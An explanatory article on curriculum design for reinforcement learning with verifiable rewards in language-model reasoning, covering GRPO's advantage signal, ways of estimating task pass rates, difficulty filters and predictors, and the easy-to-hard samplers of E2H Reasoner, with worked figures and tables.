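# Curriculum design for reinforcement learning of language-model reasoning

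## What is a training curriculum, and why does task difficulty matter?

A training curriculum is a rule that determines which tasks a machine-learning model trains on at each point of its training. As in school, the usual idea is to start with easy material and move to harder material once the learner can cope with it. For language models that learn to reason, the tasks are mostly mathematics problems, programming exercises and logic puzzles. A curriculum may present them in order of difficulty, pick them according to the model's current results, or have a model write new ones. The alternative is to sample tasks at random from all difficulty levels throughout training. This takes almost no effort to set up, so a curriculum is only worth using if it produces better results than a random mix.

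### Trial and error with an automatic check

The training method discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model samples answers and receives a reward for those that an automatic check finds correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, introduced the name. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method at the time, scores answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function. This function can compare the final answer with a stored one for mathematics, or run a test suite for code, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains.

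A language model might be asked to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25, using each number once with ordinary arithmetic. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with an expression. Each sampled attempt, including the reasoning and the final answer, is called a rollout. A rollout that ends in 3 × 7 + 25 gives 46 and earns a reward of 1, while one that ends in (25 − 7) × 3 gives 54 and earns 0. The verifier is whatever decides that an answer is correct, which here can be a few lines of code. Nobody has to show the model a worked solution. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of correct rollouts more probable and the text of wrong ones less probable. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a rollout that reaches 46 through muddled reasoning also earns 1.

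The pass rate, p, is the share of a model's attempts at a task that are correct. It depends on both the task and the model's current state, so the same puzzle can have a pass rate of 0.1 at the start of training and 0.9 near the end.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm in this literature, samples a group of rollouts on the same task, often 8 or 16, and computes an advantage for each one. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts at the puzzle succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The advantage applies to every token in the rollout, and its sign determines the direction of the update while its size determines how strongly the rollout counts.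 Because GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, it doesn't need the separate network that PPO, an older algorithm, trains to estimate one.

Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0. The puzzle adds nothing to the update, even though the eight attempts used computation. The same happens if all eight succeed, since there is no failure to compare them with.

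The all-wrong case causes the sparse-reward problem. A wrong answer earns zero however close it came, so a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information about what to change. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2026) state in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* that RLVR needs a starting model with a non-trivial chance of answering correctly. Small or weak models may never earn a reward on hard tasks, and then learning stalls.

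### How the pass rate sets the size of the update

For right-or-wrong rewards, the link between difficulty and signal has a simple formula, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, derived as follows. In a large group the average reward is close to p, and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1−p)), the value for a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1−p)/√(p(1−p)), and a wrong one has −p/√(p(1−p)). Correct rollouts turn up with probability p and wrong ones with probability 1−p. Ignoring signs, the average size of the advantage is

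p · (1−p)/√(p(1−p)) + (1−p) · p/√(p(1−p)) = 2√(p(1−p)).

This quantity peaks at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.0. It falls to 0.6 at p = 0.1 and to 0.2 at p = 0.01. The curve is symmetric, so a task the model solves 90% of the time gives the same value as one it solves 10% of the time.

This formula overstates the signal from very easy and very hard tasks, because real groups are small. It gives a task with a 1% pass rate a fifth of the maximum signal. With 8 rollouts, the chance that all fail is (1−p)⁸ and the chance that all succeed is p⁸. At p = 0.05, about 66% of groups are all wrong and add nothing to the update, whereas at p = 0.5 fewer than 1% of groups are all wrong or all right.

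| Pass rate p | Mean absolute advantage, large group | Expected value with 8 rollouts | Uniform groups of 8 | Average rollouts until one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 10% | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 43% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 66% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 92% | 100 |

The expected values for 8 rollouts follow from the exact finite-group accounting in Bay and Yearick (2026), *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The last column uses the formula 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). At p = 0.05, a group of eight produces only 0.54 of the signal predicted by the large-group formula, and at p = 0.01 about a quarter. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group signal takes 11 rollouts for a task at p = 0.5 and 69 for a task at p = 0.05.

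For pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83.2% of groups contain both successes and failures, according to *DRIFT* (2026). But real collections of problems include many tasks outside that range. Bay and Yearick analyzed Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with the results of 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. At 8 rollouts, 44% of the problems would give that model no signal. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on all 64 for another 7.2%. (Sixty-four failures do not prove that the pass rate is exactly zero, but they make a success unlikely in a group of any ordinary size.) Groups with only one outcome are also common in training runs. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,400 mathematics problems, sampled uniformly, and only 45.8% of its groups contained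 both outcomes. For a 4-billion-parameter model, 53.4% did.

The useful range of difficulty also shifts as a model improves, because tasks it once solved only some of the time become tasks it always solves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of tasks the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training, so each batch held fewer and fewer tasks that contributed to learning. Tasks that are too hard can also stall training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a run in which 85% of groups produced no gradient at the worst point, which left the model effectively frozen. A task set that suits the model at step 0 may suit it badly at step 500, which is the basic argument for changing the choice of tasks during training.

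### A large update is not the same as progress

The quantity 2√(p(1−p)) measures how strongly training on a task changes the model's parameters, but not whether that change improves performance on the tasks of interest. A curriculum that keeps p near 0.5 is therefore not necessarily the best one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they use the advantage as a stand-in for final test performance, because measuring the latter would take a complete training run for every choice of curriculum.

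Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update for one task is the product of two factors. The first is the group's standard deviation, which is exactly half the mean absolute advantage. The second is the average parameter change that favours the correct rollouts minus the average change that favours the wrong ones. The pass rate p determines the first factor, on average, but not the second. Two tasks at p = 0.5 can therefore have second factors that differ in length and direction, and a model could get a full-strength update on number puzzles that does little to improve its ability to solve geometry problems.

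The shape of the curve also depends on the algorithm. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation, so the average advantage becomes 2p(1−p), or 0.5, 0.18 and 0.02 at pass rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The peak stays at a pass rate of 0.5, but hard tasks get much less weight relative to the peak than under GRPO. Bay and Yearick simulated both algorithms, without a language model, on 6,000 artificial tasks with one adjustable parameter each. GRPO raised the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of tasks to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88.

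Grading errors can produce large updates out of nothing. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) works through a verifier that gives the wrong mark 5% of the time. Among groups of eight in which every answer is truly correct, 34% will then look mixed. If one of the eight gets a false fail, its advantage is −2.47 and each of the others gets +0.35, so the strongest push in the group is against a correct answer. (The figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven and not eight.)

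Some direct evidence also comes from dynamic sampling, a filter proposed in *DAPO* that discards all-correct and all-wrong groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *DAPO*'s training reached the same performance in fewer steps with the filter. Ellison and colleagues found a small gain from the same rule in their 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 37.7% to 38.5% average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, while generating about 1.5 times as many groups per update. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked around step 75, and from then on the run with the filter improved less than the run without it. Removing groups with zero signal probably helps more often than it hurts, but it evidently does not guarantee a better model.

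Choosing tasks by the size of their gradients can favor noisy tasks, a problem identified years before work on language-model reasoning. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used a bandit algorithm, a method for repeatedly choosing among options with uncertain rewards, to pick the next training task for a small recurrent network. One of the rewards it tested was the squared size of the gradient, which resembles choosing tasks by absolute advantage. The paper showed that the expected value of this reward is the true rate of progress plus the gradient's variance, so a noisy task whose updates point in all directions can score higher than a task whose smaller updates agree. In one experiment, the network had to copy a sequence a set number of times, with 169 combinations of length and repeats. Choosing by gradient size did much worse there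 than uniform sampling. A reward based on how much information the network's weights had absorbed solved the hardest combination about twice as fast as uniform sampling, while training on that combination alone failed completely. These were supervised networks, so the numbers do not carry over to RLVR, but the variance argument does not depend on the type of network.

### Where the idea came from

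The 2017 work answered a question left open by *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009). The 2009 paper gave the field its name and traced the idea to the "shaping" of animal behaviour and to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments, in which a network learned a simple grammar by starting small. Later researchers seriously questioned Elman's conclusions. The paper defines a curriculum more strictly than is usual today, as a sequence of training distributions that begins with the weight on easy examples and ends at the full target distribution. Variety must grow through the sequence, and no example's weight may shrink, so a scheme that drops easy tasks during training would not qualify.

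Their best-known experiment taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The network trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the general shapes. Error was lowest when it spent half of the available training time on the easy set. A network that saw both sets together from the start still did significantly worse, which suggests that the curriculum network did not do better merely because it had seen more data. In a second experiment, a language model started with the 5,000 most common words and worked up to 20,000. The curriculum lowered the average log-rank of the correct next word from 2.83 to 2.78, a small but statistically significant gain.

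In all of this work, the researchers set the pace by hand. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a learner would do better to concentrate on examples near the limit of its abilities, "neither too easy nor too hard", and Graves and colleagues used a bandit algorithm to automate that choice. Several of the reward signals they tried for the bandit did no better than uniform sampling, which they called "a surprisingly strong benchmark".

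Both approaches assume that somebody has already supplied the tasks. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues removed that assumption for agents in simulated environments such as mazes. Two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, take turns. Alice carries out some actions, and Bob must then undo or repeat them. Bob's reward falls the longer Bob takes, and Alice's reward is proportional to how much longer Bob takes than Alice. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet complete, so the tasks get harder as Bob improves. Few tasks are impossible, because Alice sets each one by performing it. However, the method only works where the environment is reversible or can be reset to its starting state.

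Current curricula for language-model reasoning fall into three kinds. A fixed schedule sets the mix of difficulties in advance for each training step. For example, the E2H Reasoner of Parashar and colleagues shifts its sampling from trivial problems to hard ones. An adaptive curriculum chooses among existing tasks based on the model's measured performance, as in the Self-Evolving Curriculum of Chen and colleagues, where a bandit algorithm samples more often from the categories with the largest absolute advantage. In a self-generated curriculum, a model writes the tasks during training, as in Absolute Zero Reasoner, where a single model both writes the problems and attempts them.

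## How is the difficulty of a task measured?

Every curriculum depends on an estimate of how hard each task is. For RLVR, the ideal measure is the current pass rate of the model in training, because it determines how much signal a group of rollouts is likely to provide. Trainers can't observe the pass rate directly, but they can estimate it by sampling, which takes a lot of compute, or use a proxy that takes less compute and tends to correlate with it.

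### Human labels and structural counts

Human difficulty labels take the least work to use where they already exist. MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems, labels each problem from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5. Parashar and colleagues train on Levels 1 to 4, which they call trivial, easy, medium and hard, and use Level 5 as the out-of-distribution test.

Using human difficulty labels assumes that problems people find hard are also hard for the model, which is true on average. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO and tested it on 500 MATH problems. The model solved 88% of Level 1, 79% of Level 2, 71% of Level 3, 48% of Level 4 and 31% of Level 5. The labels are much less informative about a single problem, since this model solved nearly a third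 of the hardest level and failed more than a tenth of the easiest. The labels also stay the same as the model improves.

The difficulty of a generated puzzle can be measured by counting some feature of its structure instead of using a label. In Blocksworld, where the model has to plan moves to rearrange blocks, Parashar and colleagues count the steps in the plan. They train on plans of 1, 2, 4 or 6 steps and use 8 steps for the out-of-distribution test. In Countdown, where the model has to combine the supplied numbers using arithmetic to reach a target such as 46, they count the numbers supplied, with two to five in training and six in the test. These counts take no extra work to obtain, and a program can generate as many tasks as needed at each level.

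A count, such as the number of steps in a plan, usually ranks tasks correctly by difficulty but doesn't show how much harder one is than another. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO solved all of the two-step Blocksworld plans, 26% of the six-step plans and 5% of the eight-step plans. Counts also leave out everything else that makes a task hard. Making 6 from 1, 2 and 3 is much easier than making 46 from 3, 7 and 25, although both puzzles have three numbers.

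A language model can also judge difficulty. In *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026), which selects programming problems for reinforcement learning, a model rates each problem on five dimensions, with most of the weight on algorithmic thinking and implementation. The method averages three ratings, then sets the boundaries between difficulty categories by comparing the ratings with success rates over four real attempts. That calibration seems wise, because *DARE* (2026) compared several estimators and found a language-model judge less accurate than two methods that predict pass rates from data. Training also converged more slowly with the judge.

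### The pass rate of another model

Sampling answers from an existing model measures difficulty more directly than a rating does. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Deng, Du and colleagues (2026) had GPT answer each question ten times before training a smaller model that reads images and text. Questions that GPT always answered correctly went into stage 1 if the reasoning took one to three steps, and into stage 2 if it took four or more. Stage 3 held questions with two to nine correct answers, and stage 4 held those with one or none.

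Measuring difficulty by a reference model's pass rate assumes that the model being trained finds the same tasks hard. If the reference model is much stronger, many of its pass rates will be at or near 1, which gives little information about which tasks the weaker model can partly solve. Deng and colleagues had to separate their first two stages by the length of the reasoning because the pass rate was 100% in both. Their third stage groups questions that GPT got right 20% of the time with questions it got right 90% of the time.

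Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes training an agent that can search the web, which makes its rollouts expensive. An 80-billion-parameter model answered each web question 32 times from memory, and the question was kept only if fewer than 30% of the answers were correct. A question that a model can answer from memory presumably teaches little about searching. For the other questions, the filter used the agent's checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning and stopped sampling a question once the result was clear. For example, one success proves that the pass rate is above zero. The two filters left 124,596 web questions and 110,086 others.

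### Sampling before training

Parashar and colleagues also sampled answers before training for two datasets without difficulty labels: GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. They showed the model one worked example, sampled 20 answers to each question and calculated the share that were wrong. They labelled questions trivial if that share was 0–25%, easy if it was 25–50%, medium if it was 50–75% and hard if it was 75–100%. The 5,000 AQuA questions alone required 100,000 answers.

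The fixed bands come from the paper's appendix, while the main text refers to quartiles of the error rates, which would put equal numbers of questions in each group. On a dataset that the model mostly solves, the "hard" quartile could then include questions with an error rate of only 30%. Multiple choice also complicates the measurement, because guessing among AQuA's five options gives a pass rate of about 0.2, which looks like partial ability.

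Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. If the true pass rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured from n answers, or its typical distance from p, is √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 0.5 and n = 20 that is about 0.11, so a measured rate of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be very surprising. A question with a true error rate of 62.5%, in the middle of the medium band, is put in the wrong band about 16% of the time, and a question near a boundary is put in the wrong band close to half the time.

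Sampling error matters more for hard tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p = 0.05, all 20 sampled answers will be wrong with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The task then looks unsolvable, although a group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success more than half the time. Reducing the chance of this mistake to below 5% requires 59 answers.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied how much sampling error changes the set of tasks that a threshold selects. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1,023 MATH problems, and counted a problem as difficult if its pass rate was at most 0.1. They defined the agreement between two independent rounds of sampling from the same model as the number of problems in both difficult sets divided by the number in either. With 8 rollouts per problem the expected agreement is 0.63, and with 16 it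 is 0.73. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts, and 0.90 takes a projected 242. These figures depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they would differ for other datasets. But the method predicted agreement well at 40 and 64 rollouts. Its predictions, fixed before sampling, were 0.81 and 0.84, and the measured values were 0.85 and 0.87.

How researchers combine the samples also matters. A single estimate from 128 rollouts gave an agreement of 0.88. When the same rollouts were split into four blocks of 32, and a problem counted as difficult only if it was difficult in every block, agreement fell to 0.79. Labels taken from training runs can be even more misleading. Chakma and colleagues identified 218 problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five runs, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in a separate round of 128 attempts.

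Unreliable labels don't necessarily make a bad filter, however. Chakma and colleagues also trained models with two versions of a difficulty filter, which removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. The models' accuracy differed by less than one point, although the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. So the noise is a bigger problem for claims about particular tasks, such as "this problem is unlearnable", than for rough selection.

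*QUBRIC* (2026) also suggests that a rough filter can be enough. It trains a 32-billion-parameter model on tasks that a judge grades against written criteria, keeping only tasks with a starting pass rate of 20–50%. A model trained without the filter scored 6.8 points lower on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. A 10–30% band did worse than the other bands tested, but it left only 3,500 examples instead of about 8,000, so the difference could be due to task difficulty, the smaller dataset, or both.

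A pass rate measured before training also goes out of date. Bae and colleagues tested this kind of filter on their 3-billion-parameter model, keeping problems with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8. When the rates came from the model's own starting checkpoint, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 26.3%, the same as with no filter. When they came from a different model with 7 billion parameters, it was 28.4%. This is surprising if the model's own pass rate should be the better measure. The 7-billion-parameter model may have solved the problems more often than the small model did before training, but less often than the small model did afterwards. Its pass rates may therefore have better reflected what the small model could do midway through training.

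### Filtering during training

GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for each task, and the fraction that are correct estimates the model's current pass rate on that task. An online filter uses this estimate to keep or drop the group before the update.

*DAPO*'s dynamic sampling is a simple example. It samples 16 answers per problem and replaces only the problems with 0 or 16 correct. This filter was the last in a series of changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. It raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain in the series. However, the filter was added on top of the earlier changes, so the eight-point gain may not apply to plain GRPO.

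One objection is that the filter discards hard tasks that could still be useful. With 16 rollouts, a task at p = 0.05 produces an all-wrong group 44% of the time, and one at p = 0.01 does so 85% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size therefore biases training toward tasks of middling difficulty, so it gives harder tasks more rollouts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* raises a different objection. It blames its disappointing result with dynamic sampling on the removal of correct answers from a group, leaving only inferior ones. That explanation doesn't fit *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps or drops whole groups.

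Bae and colleagues use stricter thresholds. Their system samples 16 rollouts for each of many problems in parallel, starting with the problems it has visited least. It adds a problem and its rollouts to the batch if the share of correct rollouts lies between a lower and an upper threshold. When the batch has 16 problems, the system cancels the unfinished rollouts and updates the model. A balanced filter has thresholds at equal distances from 0.5, such as 0.2 and 0.8, while a skewed filter removes only easy problems or only hard ones.

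| Share of correct rollouts kept | Type of filter | Average score, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | None (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 | Skewed | 24.9% |
| Above 0.2 | Skewed | 25.9% |
| Below 0.6 | Skewed | 25.8% |
| Between 0 and 1, excluding both | Balanced | 27.3% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Balanced | 28.4% |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | Balanced | 29.8% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | Balanced | 30.1% |
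| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Balanced | 29.9% |

All six skewed filters that Bae and colleagues tried did worse than plain GRPO, and all five balanced ones did better. A 7-billion-parameter model also scored higher with balanced filters: 39.6% without a filter, 39.9% when the filter removed only uniform groups, and 41.8% with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. The team did not test skewed filters at that size.

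Some of these differences are probably noise. The smaller model's headline gain of 10 points on AIME amounts to solving three more of the 30 problems. Removing only the all-wrong groups lowered the average by 1.4 points, which is odd because these groups contain no information about correctness. They may still have contributed to training through the reward's points for format and for not mixing languages. The steady improvement as the balanced filter narrows is more convincing than any single comparison.

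Bae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for intermediate difficulty. They derive a lower bound of p(1−p)/(2β²) on the distance between the starting model and the best model that training could reach on a given task, where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The bound is greatest at p = 0.5. The derivation assumes that β is much larger than 1, but Parashar and colleagues train with β = 0.001 and *DAPO* drops the penalty. When β is small, the exact expression from which Bae and colleagues derive the bound peaks near p = β, which would favor very hard tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence for their filter than the theory is.

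Narrow filters also waste many rollouts, partly because of sampling error. A group of 16 rollouts needs 7, 8 or 9 correct answers for its measured pass rate to fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Even a task with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 misses that range 45% of the time, compared with 8% for thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. In the experiments of Bae and colleagues, the 0.4–0.6 filter passed plain GRPO's best validation reward in less than half as many steps, but it needed significantly more rollouts to fill each batch, and training took longer overall. *DAPO* argues that extra sampling need not slow training much, because in many systems each step has to wait for the longest answers anyway, but the discarded rollouts still use computation.

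### Predicting pass rates without fresh rollouts

A predictor is meant to identify suitable tasks before the model generates any rollouts on them. The simplest kind keeps a separate record for each task. MoPPS, the method in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), represents each task's pass rate as a probability distribution and updates it whenever training uses the task. If the distribution starts out uniform and the model succeeds in 3 of 8 attempts, the estimated pass rate becomes (3 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.4.

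Such records do not cover tasks the model has not yet tried, and their older entries describe an earlier version of the model. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects tasks first by their past results and then by a check with the current model. Most tasks that passed the first stage but failed the second were too easy.

Sharing information between tasks can help with both problems. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small model on the results of all tasks so far, so it can estimate the pass rate of a task even without results for that task. They report training up to twice as fast as with uniform sampling. Their method also matched or beat filters that test each candidate with real rollouts, while using up to 69% fewer rollouts. They prove that an ideal predictor with access to every task's history is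 on average at least as accurate as one limited to a single task's history, though a real predictor may fall short of this.

*Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to share results between similar tasks. An embedding model turns the content and apparent difficulty of each task into a list of numbers. The method links two tasks if each is among the other's 80 nearest neighbors, then divides the graph into 320 clusters. These clusters are the starting point for 320 hidden difficulty states, each with its own success probability. Every task has some probability of belonging to each state, and linked tasks tend to share a state.

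After each training step, the method uses the new successes and failures to update each state's success probability and each task's probability of belonging to each state, including for tasks that the step did not use. Suppose a task has an 80% chance of belonging to a state with a success probability of 0.7, and a 20% chance of belonging to one with a success probability of 0.2. The graph's prediction is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. If the model has already succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts at the task, the method averages 0.60 with 0.25 to get about 0.43.

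Liu and colleagues compared the predictions with the results of 8 fresh rollouts at points throughout training. The error in the table is the average absolute difference for a single task, and the correlation is for batches of 256 tasks. The last column gives the extra computation, in hours on one A100 GPU, for three passes through 150,000 tasks.

| Method | Error, Qwen 1.5B | Correlation, Qwen 1.5B | Error, Llama 1B | Correlation, Llama 1B | Extra A100-hours |
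|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling before each step | 0.055 | 0.97 | 0.045 | 0.99 | 45–48 |
| Sampling once before training | 0.135 | 0.52 | 0.137 | 0.39 | 30–33 |
| Trained language-model predictor (PCL) | 0.356 | 0.28 | 0.191 | −0.23 | 4–7 |
| Predictor fitted to recent rollouts (VIP) | 0.184 | 0.42 | 0.201 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Separate record per task (MoPPS) | 0.214 | 0.75 | 0.218 | 0.61 | not given |
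| Graph of similar tasks | 0.183 | 0.84 | 0.131 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The graph method uses nearly 400 times less extra computation than fresh sampling and has the highest correlation of the methods that need little computation, but its error is about three times that of fresh sampling. For the Qwen model, even sampling once before training gave a smaller error per task. The correlation may also overstate the graph method's accuracy, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out within a batch of 256. The graph method's advantage over the history-based methods is clearest early in training, when most tasks have no record yet.

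Better estimates produced somewhat better models. *DARE* reports 69.4% accuracy on MATH with an embedding-based predictor and 67.4% with random selection. Liu and colleagues added their estimator to three existing training methods and tested each with two models on four benchmarks, keeping the total rollout budget the same. Scores rose in 21 of the 24 comparisons, fell in one and stayed the same in two. They calculate that chance alone would almost never produce this result, but the calculation treats the comparisons as independent, and all 24 come from only six pairs of trained models.

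The method also depends heavily on what the embedding captures. Without the instruction to encode difficulty, the error for the Qwen model rose from 0.183 to 0.309. The method seems to work beyond mathematics, with a correlation of 0.85 on 511 programming problems for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, Liu and colleagues did not test whether the estimates improved training on programming.

Old results remain a problem even when tasks share them. Liu and colleagues tried a version that forgets older results when it updates the states. For the Qwen model, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.127, but the correlation also fell, from 0.84 to 0.71, probably because fewer results were left to learn from. They kept the full history because their training methods depend mainly on the relative difficulty of tasks. A filter with fixed thresholds, such as 0.2 and 0.8, depends on the actual pass rate and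 might work better with the version that forgets.

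## How does an easy-to-hard schedule work?

E2H Reasoner (short for "easy to hard"), which Parashar and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, is one of the clearest examples of a fixed schedule. They compare four ways of sampling tasks, each with an explicit formula simple enough to work through by hand. They also argue mathematically that a curriculum can reduce the number of training samples needed, but this argument depends heavily on its assumptions.

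E2H Reasoner uses the four groups of tasks described earlier (trivial, easy, medium and hard) to get around sparse rewards. To solve a Countdown puzzle with six numbers, a model has to do arithmetic, judge how far a partial result is from the target, and backtrack from dead ends. A puzzle with two numbers takes little more than arithmetic, so a weak model has a real chance of earning a reward. Trainers could instead reward each skill separately on the hard puzzle, but they would have to design those rewards by hand for every type of task.

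### The four samplers

At each step t of a run with T steps, a sampler gives each of the K groups a probability, and the trainer draws tasks accordingly. A staged sampler, the traditional form of curriculum, trains on one group at a time. If stage k starts at step τₖ, the probability of group k is

S(t, k) = 1 for τₖ ≤ t < τₖ₊₁, and 0 otherwise.

Parashar and colleagues see two risks in this schedule. Before the switch to a harder group, the model may overfit to trivial tasks, for instance by settling on short answers that earn the reward without much reasoning. After the switch, it may forget how to solve the earlier tasks.

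A balanced sampler mixes tasks at random, with an equal share from each of the K difficulty groups, so S(t, k) = 1/K. Ordinary GRPO training is similar, but sampling uniformly from a dataset gives equal shares only if the difficulty groups are the same size. A random mix avoids forgetting, but it includes hard tasks from the first step, when the model rarely earns a reward on them.

The cosine sampler moves gradually from mostly easier tasks to mostly harder ones. Its weights, which the trainer divides by their sum to get probabilities, are

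S(t, k) = αₜ(K − k − 1) + (1 − αₜ)k, where αₜ = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)).

With four groups, numbered 0 to 3 from trivial to hard, the weights start at 3, 2, 1 and 0 and end at 0, 1, 2 and 3. During training, αₜ falls from 1 to 0 and sets the balance between the starting and final weights. The groups must be numbered from 0 here, although the paper numbers them from 1 in its other formulas. Numbering from 1 would give the hardest group a starting weight of −1, which cannot be a probability.

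The Gaussian sampler places the groups at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and moves a point xₜ along it, from 0 at the start of training to K − 1 at the end. The nearer a group is to the point, the more often the sampler draws from it:

S(t, k) = exp(−(xₜ − μₖ)²/(2σ²)), where xₜ = (t/T)^β · (K − 1).

Here μₖ is the position of group k, and the trainer again divides the weights by their sum. The cosine sampler has nothing to tune, whereas the Gaussian sampler has two settings, β and σ. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength β in the previous section.)

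### An example with four groups

Suppose a run lasts 1,600 steps, as in the E2H experiments, and has reached step 400, a quarter of the way through. For the cosine sampler, cos(π/4) is about 0.707, so αₜ is about 0.854. The weight of the trivial group is 3 × 0.854, or about 2.56. The four weights always sum to 6, so the sampler draws trivial tasks about 43% of the time.

For the Gaussian sampler with β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the point is at 3 × √0.25 = 1.5, halfway between easy and medium. Those two groups are each 0.5 away and have a weight of exp(−0.5), or 0.607. The trivial and hard groups are each 1.5 away and have a weight of exp(−4.5), or 0.011. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives easy and medium tasks about 49% of the draws each, and trivial and hard tasks about 1% each.

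| Sampler at step 400 of 1,600 | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, four equal stages (just after the first switch) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cosine | 42.7% | 30.9% | 19.1% | 7.3% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 1.0% | 17.8% | 53.8% | 27.4% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 0.9% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 0.9% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

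β controls how quickly the point moves toward harder groups. At β = 1 its speed is constant. Below 1 it moves fast at first and then slows down, so the model spends less of the run on easy material. In a 1,600-step run, the point reaches the easy group at step 20 with β = 0.25, at step 178 with β = 0.5 and at step 370 with β = 0.75. It reaches the medium group at steps 316, 711 and 932.

σ controls how tightly the sampler concentrates on the groups nearest the point. When the point is exactly on the easy group, that group gets 99.9% of the draws with σ = 0.25, 79% with σ = 0.5 and 54% with σ = 0.75. A small σ therefore makes the sampler behave almost like a staged one, while a large σ keeps the neighboring groups in the mix. The experiments used only the three pairs of settings in the table, in which σ falls as β rises. If one pair does better than another, it is hard to tell whether the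 speed or the concentration was responsible.

Over a full run, the cosine sampler uses each group exactly as often as the balanced sampler does, because each group's above-average share in one half of training cancels out its below-average share in the other. Only the order differs. The Gaussian sampler changes both the order and the overall mix, so either could explain an improvement over balanced sampling. The paper gives these totals for Blocksworld:

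| Training method | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| Balanced | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| Cosine | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 1,628 | 2,997 | 4,595 | 3,580 | 12,800 |

The Gaussian row does not quite match the published formula, which gives about 580 trivial, 2,860 easy, 5,530 medium and 3,840 hard samples. The code may therefore differ somewhat from the equation.

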